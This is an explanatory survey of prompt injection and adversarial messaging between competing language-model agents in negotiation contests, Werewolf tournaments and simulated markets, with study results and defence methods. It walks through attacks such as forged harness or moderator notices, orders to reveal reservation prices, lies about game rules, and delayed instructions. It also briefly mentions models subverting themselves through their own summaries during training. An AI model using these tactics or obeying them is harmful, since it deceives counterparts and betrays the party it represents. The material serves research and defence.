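# Adversarial messages and instruction injection between competing language-model agents

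## What counts as an adversarial message between competing agents?

A language-model agent is a program that describes a situation to a large language model, asks it for a decision and carries that decision out, usually many times in a row. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about a negotiation competition between agents, reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents to negotiate supplier deals. When two agents with opposed goals meet, much of what each one reads was written by the other. Most of this text is ordinary competitive talk, such as offers, arguments and bluffs. But an opponent can also write text that gives orders to the model reading it, or that looks like a notice from whoever runs the encounter, and models sometimes act on such text as if it came from their own side.

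Researchers study this mainly in arenas, tests in which agents play each other and are scored or ranked by the outcomes. Arenas have become popular because fixed question sets become less useful as models improve, while opponents improve along with the models. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for building Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where models play chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. They also wanted results that no human or model judge has to interpret. But the result alone doesn't show how an agent won, and in games where players can talk, it may have won through what it said to the others.

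### How a match runs

A price negotiation shows the parts of a match most plainly. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, had one agent sell an object to another. The harness, meaning the software that runs a match, told only the seller that the object had cost 40 to produce, and told only the buyer that it was willing to pay 60. In negotiation theory 60 is the buyer's reservation price, the worst price at which it should still accept a deal. If the two agree on a price $p$, their gains are

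$$s_{\text{seller}} = p - 40, \qquad s_{\text{buyer}} = 60 - p.$$

The two gains always add up to 20, and the price only determines how the two sides split that total. At a price of 50, each side gains 10. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything.

To start a match, the harness builds a prompt for each agent from the rules, the agent's role and its private number. The seller goes first. Its model returns text in labelled fields: its name, resources and goal, its private reasoning, an answer to any offer on the table, a message, and a newly proposed trade. The harness withholds the reasoning, which might give away the seller's strategy, and puts the message and the proposal into the buyer's next prompt. The buyer replies in the same format, and the two alternate until one side accepts or ten rounds have passed. The harness then calculates the payoffs and saves the whole game.

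Later arenas keep this basic structure but vary the details. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) let the acting agent send a free-form message, take a structured action, or do both, and either side may walk away. Harnesses also differ in how they handle replies that can't be parsed as a legal move. Wang and colleagues exclude the episode from their analysis, while Game Arena's Werewolf games allow some retries and then make the agent forfeit its turn. An attack that only made its target produce gibberish would therefore benefit the attacker in Game Arena but be excluded from Wang and colleagues' results.

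Games with more players require more tracking of who can see what. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who kill a villager each night. During the day, the players argue about who the werewolves are and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers' side includes a Seer, who can learn one player's identity each night, and a Doctor, who can protect someone. Game Arena's version has eight players and a software moderator that switches between day and night and logs every statement, vote and night action. Each log entry lists who may see it, and each agent's prompt contains the entries that agent may see. Agents also reason in private before they speak. In *WOLF* (2025), another Werewolf test, researchers can read this private reasoning afterwards, but the other players never see it.

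Arenas also differ in who writes the private instructions, which determines where hostile text comes from. Game Arena gives every model the same kind of prompt, so the competition is between models. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held the model constant and had 278 people write prompts that competed in 180,098 negotiations. In that competition, a person thinks of the adversarial tactic and the agent carries it out in its messages. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a search procedure creates the attack by generating variants of the attacker's prompt, playing each one against a fixed target, and keeping those that earn the most.

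Studies also score outcomes differently. Bianchi and colleagues count a win whenever one agent ends with more than the other, and they also report average payoffs. A count of wins alone does not distinguish a seller who closes at 51 from one who closes at 75. Vaccaro and colleagues score the value an agent claims for itself, the value the pair creates together, the impression the agent leaves on its counterpart, and the number of turns it needs.

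### The channels

A channel is any route by which text written by one agent reaches another. Chat is the obvious one, but arenas and simulated markets contain several more:

- Free-text messages accompany formal offers in most negotiation arenas. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, allows them beside each proposed quantity and payment.
- Offers can carry text themselves. In the simulated market that Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built at Microsoft, a business proposes an order by listing item names, quantities and prices. A price field that accepts only a number has no room for a sentence. An item name does.
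- Names and descriptions reach agents before any conversation starts. A business in the same market supplies both when it registers, and the search function shows them to customers' agents.
- Public statements in a social game go into the log. Every other player's model reads them, and reads them again on each later turn, because the harness sends the full history every time.
- Private groups, such as the one in which the werewolves agree on a victim, are channels with a smaller audience.
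- Shared memory lets one agent leave text for another to find later, possibly in a different application.

Some arenas give competing agents no way to send each other written messages. In Game Arena, for example, chess and poker players exchange only moves and bets.

Many designers separate binding offers from talk. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) does this so that a program can compute each side's payoff without interpreting prose. Adversarial messages can still reach the opponent, because the talk appears in its prompt next to the offer.

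### Where the term comes from

The central attack got its name, prompt injection, on 12 September 2022. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the translation task and print something else, and GPT-3 followed it even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, argued that this was a security flaw and proposed the name.

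Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless program builds a database command by pasting a username into a template, and an attacker registers a username that contains a command of its own. Applications built on GPT-3 assembled their prompts in the same way, by joining the developer's instructions to untrusted text. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that this was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the architecture of the time.

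In these first cases the attacker typed directly into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described the next step, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository, and the model reads them while working for someone else. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat and other systems, and pointed out that a compromised model could write the instructions into memory shared with other applications.

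The models in both episodes are now generations out of date, but the distinction is still useful for placing the arena case, which is a form of indirect injection. It differs from planting text on a web page, which a model may never retrieve, because the harness delivers the opponent's text on every turn as part of the rules.

### Five kinds of message

If the seller in the 40/60 negotiation wants more than an even split, its agent can write at least five kinds of text to get it.

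The first is honest argument. The seller truthfully says that the object is in perfect condition, or that a price of 50 would divide the gain equally. A price near 50 is a natural result.

In-game deception is a false statement about something within the game, such as the speaker's role, limits or intentions. For example, the seller says the object cost it 57 when it actually cost 40. A buyer that believes this thinks there is only 3 to share and may settle at 59, which gives the seller 19 and the buyer 1. The lie gives the buyer no reason to pay more than 60, though, because the buyer knows what the object is worth to it. Some games require deception. *WOLF*, for instance, prompts werewolves to hide their role and mislead the other players.

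Manipulative pressure is an attempt to make the other agent more willing to concede, without necessarily telling it anything new about the game. Examples include pleading, insults, flattery and invented urgency. Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to fake desperation and beg, and found that this could raise their payoffs by 20% against an ordinary GPT-4. Insults were riskier because they caused more negotiations to collapse. In a game about dividing 100 dollars, a "cunning" persona that humiliated its opponent came out ahead in 82% of the games that had a winner, but its average payoff of about 49 was no better than that of an agent without the persona. Pressure is often mixed with lies. Microsoft researchers generated tactics for a simulated coffee-bean market, including one in which a heartbroken buyer laments its own lowball bid. In another, the buyer claims that a random number generator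 set its price and that it cannot override the result, which is in-game deception.

An injected instruction is an order placed in a channel so that the model reading it carries it out, when it should weigh it as a statement from its opponent. Goodside's translation examples are the pure form, since the order claimed no authority. In the price negotiation, the seller's message might direct the buyer's agent to state its maximum before replying. If the agent complies, the seller learns that the maximum is 60, asks for 59 and holds firm, and the split is again 19 to 1. The buyer is sensible to accept, since 1 is better than nothing, but the damage happened a turn or two earlier, when it revealed its limit.

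With a forged system message, the opponent goes further and makes its text look as if it came from the harness, the game moderator or the agent's own operator. For example, the seller might imitate a harness notice and claim that this run rewards quick agreement and that 75 is within the approved range. If the buyer accepts 75, the seller gains 35 and the buyer loses 15. The deal creates only 20, so the other 15 of the seller's gain comes from the buyer's loss.

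An agent can also forge a message to get a secret. MIT Sloan reports that Inject+Voss, an entry in the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction. The message asked the opponent to list three offers, from its opening bid to its best and final one, and falsely assured it that the sender would not see the answer. Inject+Voss then bargained normally. In Pactum's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, the entrant recounts that the agent asked "How am I supposed to do that?" whenever the opponent proposed something worse than what the opponent had already revealed. This is almost exactly the 59 case, with a forged message used to extract the limit and a stock negotiating phrase used to exploit it.

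Published labels do not always match these distinctions. Bansal and colleagues tested two "prompt injection" strategies in restaurant descriptions, and both are forged system messages. The milder one pretends that the description has ended and that a real system instruction follows, telling customers' agents to pick this restaurant. The stronger one poses as an emergency override, accuses named and unnamed rivals of disease outbreaks and fraud, and forbids agents to contact them. It also contains a good deal of in-game deception.

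### The dividing test

The first three kinds of message work by changing what the agent believes about the game, while the last two work by changing whom it obeys. A buyer that believes a false cost figure is still bargaining for its own side, though on bad information, whereas a buyer that prints its limit because a message told it to is briefly following the seller's orders.

This is easier to apply if we suppose that the reading model knows for certain that its opponent wrote every word of the message. A bluff about costs might still succeed, because sellers sometimes do have high costs and the buyer cannot check. The forged notice would fail, and so would the bare order if the agent understood that it had no obligation to obey its opponent. A forged message also creates a false belief, but that belief is about who wrote the text, and the harm comes from the supposed author's authority.

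Pressure fits the test least well. An opponent that begs may not change any of the target's beliefs, and it gives no orders. Pressure belongs with argument and deception mainly because the target still decides on its own behalf, even if badly, and can still walk away.

Classifying a message requires reading the transcript, because different kinds of message can lead to the same final price. A price of 59 could come from patient, honest bargaining, a lie about costs or a stolen limit. A price of 75 is more suspicious, especially if the experimenters told both agents to reject loss-making offers, as they did in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, but the buyer may still have made a mistake. Bianchi and colleagues describe a game in which Claude 2.1 agreed to hand over 10 dollars it did not have, after GPT-3.5 made a muddled proposal that nobody had designed as an attack.

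Wang and colleagues reject this way of sorting and define adversarial behaviour by its outcomes. Any policy that reliably pushes the target towards worse payoffs counts as a successful adversary, whatever its messages look like. This definition is practical because a program can compute payoffs and nobody has to judge intent. It also covers harmful messages that a search for typical injection phrases would miss. But it puts an honest seller who bargains well in the same class as one who forges a notice from the harness.

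It also affects how to interpret their findings. They report that their trained attackers did not rely mainly on injection and used "negotiation-style tactics" such as urgency and invented constraints. But they print one representative attack for each of their four games, and three of the four are written as official notices, one each from a proctor, the evaluation harness and a settlement system. In the harness example, the attacker is a buyer who offers 12 and then 18 for a day's use of a computer chip and warns in the notice that the grader penalises haggling. The seller's cost was 40, so accepting would have meant a loss of 28 or 22. All three notices are forged system messages by the obedience test. The harness example also contains an explicit injected order to ignore earlier pricing rules and accept, and Wang and colleagues themselves label it a prompt injection.

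Their fourth example is harder to classify. The attacker, speaking as itself, tells its opponent that the game calculates each player's gain as the total pool minus that player's share, so an offer of 25 out of 100 is really worth 75. In fact, each player had a cost of 30, so accepting 25 would have meant losing 5. The attacker gives no order and claims no one else's authority. It lies about the rules, so the ceiling on lies about one's own position doesn't apply. The seller in the 40/60 game could similarly say that the organisers have raised the buyer's valuation by 20 this round. A buyer that believed this would accept a price of 75, expecting to gain 5, and lose 15.

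A bot in a Werewolf tournament for agents came even closer to sending adversarial messages, because it lied about the rules. The entrant's undated post, *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon*, explains that the bot always claimed to be the Seer. When the real Seer objected, the bot said that there were two, and in some versions that the moderator had mentioned adding it as the second. The organisers' instructions to every agent, posted as *Rules for Agents*, describe a single Seer. The entrant recalls one game in which the Seer had correctly identified the bot as a wolf and the other players were ready to execute it, but they executed someone else after hearing this story. The entrant later guessed that lying about the rules is "a form of jailbreak", the usual word for talking a model out of its restrictions.

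Under the obedience test, the bot's claim is probably still deception. The bot spoke under its own name, the other agents kept trying to win for their own teams, and their prompts contained the sentence that contradicted its story. The case is close because the bot cited the moderator, the only participant whose word on the rules the players are supposed to accept. The same claim, in nearly the same words, would have been a forged system message if the bot had formatted it to look like an announcement from the moderator.

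## Why does an agent sometimes obey its opponent's text?

Formatting can make a language model treat a lie as an order because the model receives everything it reads as one text. In the price negotiation, the harness arranges the buyer's prompt, including the seller's latest words, as a list of messages and gives each one a role. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, describe the usual roles: system messages hold standing instructions, user messages hold requests, assistant messages hold the model's own earlier output, and tool messages hold material such as files and search results. Software then joins the messages into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, with special tokens to mark where each role begins.

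The model runs the same computation over the seller's message as over the rest of its input, and it chooses its next token based on the whole sequence. Role markers are the main sign of who wrote what, but they record only the role that the harness picked. The usual roles don't include "opponent", so the harness has to put the seller's words under another role. A user message is an obvious choice because models are trained to answer user messages.

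Developers train language models on many examples in which a response carries out a request. This makes the models useful, but it also means they tend to follow text phrased as an order wherever it appears. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared this to a computer that runs every program, including those supplied by strangers, in kernel mode, with full access to the machine.

When the seller in the 40/60 game orders the buyer to state its maximum, the buyer's prompt ends in a clear request, and a reply containing the number 60 is a natural continuation. Whether the model gives that reply depends on how strongly its earlier instructions and training discourage it.

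### Misjudging who is speaking

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the role markers count inside the model. They took ordinary web text that contained no instructions and wrapped identical passages in the markers for five roles: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's private reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). For each token $t$, a model computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, $h_t$. Ye and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to work out from the hidden state which marker surrounded the token. Since the passages were the same for every role, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. Its output for the reasoning role is

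$$\text{CoTness}(t) = P(\text{CoT} \mid h_t),$$

the probability that the model represents the token as part of its own reasoning. "Userness" and "Toolness" are the same measure for user and tool text.

They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. The reasoning passages averaged 85% CoTness with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, labeling all of it as the user's text, the reasoning passages still averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness. Other roles showed the same pattern. In one model, user-style text averaged 99.7% Userness inside user markers and 87.6% inside tool markers.

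The probe was trained only on role markers, yet it responded to style. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model represents "marked as this role" and "sounds like this role" as the same thing, and that style determines the represented role when the two conflict. An attacker normally can't write the genuine markers but can imitate the style. A plain statement that the text below comes from the user can also shift the probe's reading.

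The behavioural tests matter more than the classifier evidence, because a model may not act on what the classifier detects. Ye and colleagues gave agents a web page to summarise, with a hidden command to upload a private file. A fake user command on its own succeeded in 0–2% of 100 attempts for most models, and in 26% for the weakest performer, gpt-oss-20b. Adding invented reasoning in the style of the target model's own thoughts raised success to 56–70%. In a separate test with harmful chat requests, the style of the invented reasoning mattered much more than its quality. Absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%, but rewording the forgeries to keep the argument and remove the model's characteristic phrasing cut success from 61% to 10%.

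Ordinary injections followed the same pattern. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most. The probe took these measurements before the model began writing its reply.

This is a good explanation of why a forged notice from a proctor or a harness can work. The forgery is written like a real notice, and that may be enough for the model to give it the same authority. The experiments used web pages and chat requests, though, so applying their results to bargaining messages is an inference.

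Ye and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model can resist. It may recognise that the text came from a low-authority source and ignore any commands in it, whatever their wording. Or it may recognise a familiar attack, such as a request for a file of passwords, and refuse because its training contained many like it. They argue that current defences rely mostly on recognising familiar attacks. If they are right, such defences are poorly suited to arenas, where a message that asks a buyer to list its next three offers doesn't look like data theft and would be a reasonable request in many other settings.

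### When the harness gets the author wrong

The model can also get the speaker right, as far as its prompt allows, and still follow the opponent's orders, because the harness has mislabelled them. He and colleagues study this in coding agents. They sort a model's input into three levels of authority,

$$\text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system-effective},$$

where the top level covers system prompts and similar standing instructions. A piece of content $c$ first enters the agent at some level $P(c)$. Each time the harness builds a new prompt, at step $\tau$, it assigns the content a level again, $P_{\text{har}}^{(\tau)}(c)$. The content has gained authority it should not have whenever

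$$P_{\text{har}}^{(\tau)}(c) > P(c).$$

Text can move from tool level to user level when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent reads something in a file and passes it on as a task, which the harness presents to the second agent as a user message. He and colleagues demonstrated this using GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model refused a plainly dangerous request when it was in a file but carried out the same request when it arrived as a delegated task. A separate model that reviewed risky actions rated the action as high-risk but approved it on the mistaken grounds that the user had asked for it. Across the harnesses and permission settings they tested, content that had moved from tool level to user level achieved the attacker's aim 97.3% of the time on average.

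An opponent's text can forge a trusted role, or the harness can assign it one by mistake. Ye and colleagues' experiments show the first problem, in which the harness marks the text's role correctly but the model gives the marker too little weight. In the second, the model follows a marker that is wrong. Training models to follow role markers more closely would help with forgery but could make the harness's mistakes more harmful. An arena arguably makes such a mistake, even without an attack, when it pastes an opponent's chat into a user message introduced only by the words "your opponent says".

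A harness can also misread a model's reply when it extracts the move. In a negotiation with labelled fields, a parser has to find each field in the reply. Suppose the seller's message contains the label for accepting an offer, and the buyer's model quotes that message while explaining why it refuses. A parser that takes the first acceptance label it finds will record a deal. Replacing the buyer's model with a more resistant one would not help, because the error is in the parser.

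A seller can also forge a harness notice if the buyer's harness pastes messages into the prompt unchanged. The seller writes the label that ends the message field, then the label that opens a harness notice, and the text that follows looks like a genuine notice. This closely resembles SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after. The attack works only if the harness lets the seller imitate its formatting and the buyer's model acts on the forged notice, so it is partly a failure of each.

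A researcher can't distinguish these cases from transcripts that show only the final moves. The researcher has to compare what the opponent wrote, the exact prompt that the target's model received, and the model's reply before the program extracted a move from it.

### Messages that act later

If the harness resends the history on every turn, an injected message has several chances to work, and its instruction can be set to take effect later. For example, a seller could write in round two that the buyer should accept any offer below 80 from round six onwards. The instruction would still be in the buyer's prompt in round six, even if the seller's message in that round was harmless.

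If the buyer's model goes along with a false claim, its own reply can strengthen that claim. Suppose the buyer replies that it understands the organisers have approved 75. On the next turn, the model receives that sentence as an assistant message. Ye and colleagues describe the assistant role as a signal to the model that the text is its own output, to be trusted and continued.

Long games add a further risk because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Willison explains that agent systems handle this limit by compaction, which means summarising everything so far when space runs short and carrying on from the summary. A summary can easily omit who said what. "The seller claimed that the organisers had approved 75" might become "the organisers have approved 75", and then neither the markers nor the style would reveal the source. Summaries can also carry instructions. Willison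 reports that OpenAI caught some of its models, during training, subverting themselves through the text of their own summaries.

Memory that outlasts a single match works in much the same way. He and colleagues reproduced their attack with saved goals and scheduled tasks, which their harnesses store and later present to the model as user messages. An arena that lets agents keep notes between matches could therefore let an opponent influence games it isn't playing in. The cause would also be hard to find, since the later game's transcript would contain no message from the attacker.

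### Ranking instructions by source

The main defense developers build into the model itself is instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches it whose instructions to follow when they conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* took the idea from operating systems, which give different programs different privileges. The method used three levels of privilege and trained the model on invented examples of conflict. In the price game, one might pair an operator's instruction to keep the valuation secret with a request for it in a lower-ranked message, and training would reward the model for keeping the secret. The first version used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

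Ordinary training data may reinforce a model's tendency to give system text more weight. He and colleagues point out that models in recorded conversations nearly always follow their system messages, so a model will learn this tendency just by learning the patterns in such data.

Later work has tried finer rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy in which training penalizes violations at the top more heavily. According to the paper, no earlier published method used more than three or four levels or adjusted the training penalty for the seriousness of a violation.

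OpenAI and Anthropic publish specifications of how their models should rank instructions. In He and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's Model Spec has a chain of command of root, system, developer and user instructions, and tool outputs carry no authority by default. Anthropic's specification for Claude has a related ranking of the parties whose instructions count, but the ranking is explicitly not strict. An opposing agent has no place in OpenAI's chain. If its message arrives as a tool output, the model may use it as information but doesn't have to obey it. If the harness delivers the same message as a user message, the label gives it a user's authority, and the model has to work out from the wording that the "user" is quoting someone else.

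The hierarchy does nothing about in-game deception, since it settles only conflicts between instructions.

### How often current models give in

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September. Anthropic has since released a successor, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The card reports two kinds of test that give very different impressions.

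The first is a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI testing bodies and with model developers. It contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models, in 37 scenarios that involve coding, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. Each attack, if successful, would cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The probability that an attacker succeeds at least once against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. After fifteen attempts, it was 4.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of the other companies' models. For most of those models, it was between 24% and 53%.

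Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's protections against injection, but with its general classifiers for dangerous cyber and biology requests. When a classifier blocked a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead, which happened in 23% of Fable 5.1's runs. This substitution doesn't seem to have improved Fable 5.1's result, because attacks succeeded about as often whichever model answered. The comparison between companies is less exact because, as Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tested rival models through their public interfaces, with whatever safeguards those included.

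In the second test, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer ones. Anthropic ran the test with and without its injection probes, which check tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. These probes are a safeguard and are unrelated to Ye and colleagues' measuring tool. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success, for models using extended reasoning.

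| Model | Without injection probes | With injection probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 2.42% (20 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 0.39% (11 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 0.09% (5 of 40) |

Fable 5.1 was the most resistant model in the first test and one of the least resistant in the second. Resistance evidently depends heavily on the attack, and a more capable model isn't always safer. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It also calls the second test deliberately permissive, because real attackers can rarely practise on the exact task.

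The scenarios differed greatly as well. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had an independent 9.26% chance of success, the chance that a given scenario would survive 200 attempts would be

$$(1 - 0.0926)^{200} \approx 4 \times 10^{-9}.$$

Yet the attacks failed in nine of the 40 scenarios. Some scenarios must be far easier to attack than others, so the average is a poor guide to any particular new one.

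OpenAI's results also depend on how the attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks delivered directly in chat and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

None of these figures estimates how often a current model would obey an opponent in a negotiation. The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark aim at actions that models learn to treat as dangerous, while an opponent may only want a number. Anthropic's injection probes inspect tool results, so an arena that delivers chat as user messages may inadvertently bypass them. Arenas resemble the second test in that entrants can often rehearse against the same models and rules before the contest.

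### Do models trust other agents more?

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim about trust between agents, that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. The paper tested whether 18 models would install malicious software when the command reached them by three different routes. When the command was in the user's prompt, 17 models ran it at least once. When it was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, 15 did. When one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, all 18 models ran it in the second agent's position, including the three that had resisted the document (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4).

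The counts are less dramatic than they look. The "100%" is the share of models that were vulnerable, not the attack success rate, and a model counted as vulnerable if a single attempt worked across six prompts with up to three runs each. Most of the models had already failed the other two tests, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

A bigger difficulty is that the second agent's only job was to execute whatever the first one sent, which in effect made the first agent its user or boss. The result may show that models trust other AI systems too much, but it could equally show that a model obeys its assigned superior, which fits He and colleagues' finding about delegated tasks. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because it never tested how the second agent would respond to the same command from a peer it had no duty to serve.

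A follow-up by Lupinacci and colleagues points towards the second explanation. They gave three of the models a tool meant only for checking a network connection. Direct prompts and poisoned documents could still insert a harmful command into it. The message from the fellow agent failed on all three models, because the second agent picked out the network address it needed and dropped the rest. With a more flexible tool, the attack through the fellow agent worked again. The failure with the connection-checking tool would be hard to explain if models simply trusted other agents more than documents.

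A model may also obey an instruction it has identified as malicious, as five models did when they ran the command in the direct test. A buyer in an arena might therefore note in its private reasoning that a message looks like a trick and still comply.

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) designed malicious prompts that copy themselves from agent to agent, and found that groups of agents were highly susceptible even when they didn't share all their messages publicly. Lupinacci and colleagues report that more powerful models carried out these attacks more effectively. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker needs no access to the agents' private channels because each compromised agent passes the text on in its normal output. The survey cites an extreme case in which a doctored image given to one agent spread to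 over a million others.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tried 14 routes of attack on a system of six agents and measured an overall success rate of 31.2% before adding any defences. This is probably a better guide to what happens across a range of attacks than Lupinacci and colleagues' 100%, although it too depends on one system.

All of these studies used agents that were supposed to work together. A coding agent should usually do what the agent coordinating the project asks, and a system in which every agent doubted every other would get little done. A buyer in an arena is told in its prompt that the seller wants a higher price. That could make it much more suspicious, and the figures for cooperating agents would then overstate the danger. But an opponent has reasons to attack that a colleague lacks, and it can keep adjusting its messages as the buyer replies.

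A fairly simple experiment could measure the effect of telling a model that a message comes from its opponent. Researchers would send the same model the same order in the same kind of message, changing only whether they describe the sender as the user's assistant, an unknown agent or an opponent. They would then repeat the test with a forged notice. The word "opponent" would probably make the model less likely to obey the plain order, since it would have a reason to ignore it. The word might have much less effect on obedience to the notice, which is written to look as if it came from someone else.

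## Do injected instructions win negotiations and market contests?

The best-known win by injection came in Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition. Inject+Voss, an entry that sent its opponents a forged system message asking for their future offers, took first place for value claimed. It did not win overall, and nobody entered the same agent without the forged message, so it is hard to tell how much the message helped. Microsoft's simulated market gives better evidence of injection's effect. Injected text there captured every payment from some models and almost none from others.

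### How the MIT competition worked

Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the contest took place in February 2025. Each entrant wrote a single prompt and had no other control over the agent. Entrants could first test their drafts against each other in negotiations over the price of a used lamp. In the preliminary round, 254 agents then negotiated over a used table. The final had 197 agents and three scenarios: the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each contract covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions across them.

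Every agent in the final met every other agent twice in each scenario, once in each role. That makes

$$197 \times 196 = 38{,}612$$

negotiations per scenario and 115,836 in the whole final. The rankings settled after about 200 negotiations per agent, and each agent played 392 per scenario. A high rank is therefore very unlikely to reflect luck or an easy draw of opponents.

All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so they differed mainly in their prompts. Each system prompt began by telling the agent to forget everything about negotiation, act as "a clean slate" and take all behaviour from the advice provided. The organisers added this opening because agents in pilot tests followed their entrants' strategies more closely with it. The role and the facts of the scenario came next, followed by the entrant's own text.

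Taivo Pungas, who wrote Inject+Voss and described the contest for his employer, Pactum, says the harness delivered the opponent's messages as user messages with role labels. Nobody told the entrants this, and they had to learn how the system behaved by trial and error.

Both features of the harness may have helped the forged message. It arrived in the role whose requests models normally carry out, and under an instruction hierarchy the target had a reason to refuse only if its system prompt said to keep its limit secret. A model might still refuse because it knows that negotiators normally hide their limits, but every agent in this harness had instructions to set such knowledge aside. If those instructions mattered, the same attack would work less well against an agent with ordinary instructions, even on the same model.

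### How the organisers scored it

In the price negotiations, value claimed was the gap between the agreed price and the agent's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. This is what a negotiator can get elsewhere, such as the price of the same chair in a used-furniture shop. If $p$ is the agreed price and $b$ is each agent's own alternative,

$$v_{\text{seller}} = p - b_{\text{seller}}, \qquad v_{\text{buyer}} = b_{\text{buyer}} - p,$$

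and both sides score zero without a deal. In the contract negotiations an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and it received 500 if the talks failed.

AI agents filled in a standard questionnaire about fairness, the relationship, the outcome and the process to measure the impression left on the counterpart. Vaccaro and colleagues checked this method on 228 ratings from people who had negotiated in another study. The AI ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.576, but left about two-thirds of the variation in the human ratings unexplained.

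Inject+Voss was among the best agents at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. The overall ranking balanced the two, so the poor impression kept it from first place. The overall winner, NegoMate, was prompted to work through its role, its goals, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before bargaining, and to hide this analysis from its counterpart. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and left the second-best impression of any agent.

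Vaccaro and colleagues connect the poor impression to research showing that exploitative tactics damage relationships between people. Another possible explanation is that the questionnaire asks about satisfaction with the outcome. When two agents bargain over the price of a chair, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent that claims a lot by any method will tend to leave some counterparts unhappy. This can't fully explain the poor impression, because at least one entry, Therapist 2.0, was good at both claiming value and pleasing the other side.

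The organisers let the result of Inject+Voss stand. They called the tactic a technical exploitation and urged developers to build defences against it, but also said a new theory of negotiation would have to explain it as a strategy. MIT Sloan Executive Education reports that Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, listed the gullibility of some bots among the lessons of the event. He told Walsh that AI negotiators "can be exploited in ways humans cannot be exploited."

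### Did the forged message do the work?

Vaccaro and colleagues write that prompt injection was important in determining how agents performed. Their evidence is thin, consisting mainly of the ranking of one agent, which combined the forged message with a stock reply to bad offers and whatever else its prompt contained. They acknowledge that such tactics emerged unplanned, that they did not test them systematically, and that their data could not support a thorough comparison.

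Pungas, the entrant, tells Pactum's readers that he could often get close to an opponent's limit by pretending to have lost his notes and asking for a reminder of its offers. This is a lie about the game, but it doesn't involve forged authority. The forged message should therefore be compared with an agent that simply asks, and its advantage over that agent could be small.

He also describes a slower method. His agent opened with a reasonable price and then proposed steadily worse terms, adding absurd extras such as bags of chips or a wedding invitation to keep the conversation going. This could push an opponent to its minimum. Telling bots that they had already offered a good price failed, as did trying to set off their safety training. The false reminder failed even though the forged notice had worked on the same model, so GPT-4o-mini evidently did not accept everything an opponent told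 it.

Pungas found that once an opponent had revealed its preferences, it tended to stick to them. This fits the way a model treats its own earlier replies as text to continue. The forged message could therefore have helped the attacker both by revealing the target's preferences and by committing the target to them. A target that has just written down its final offer may be less likely to insist on a better one.

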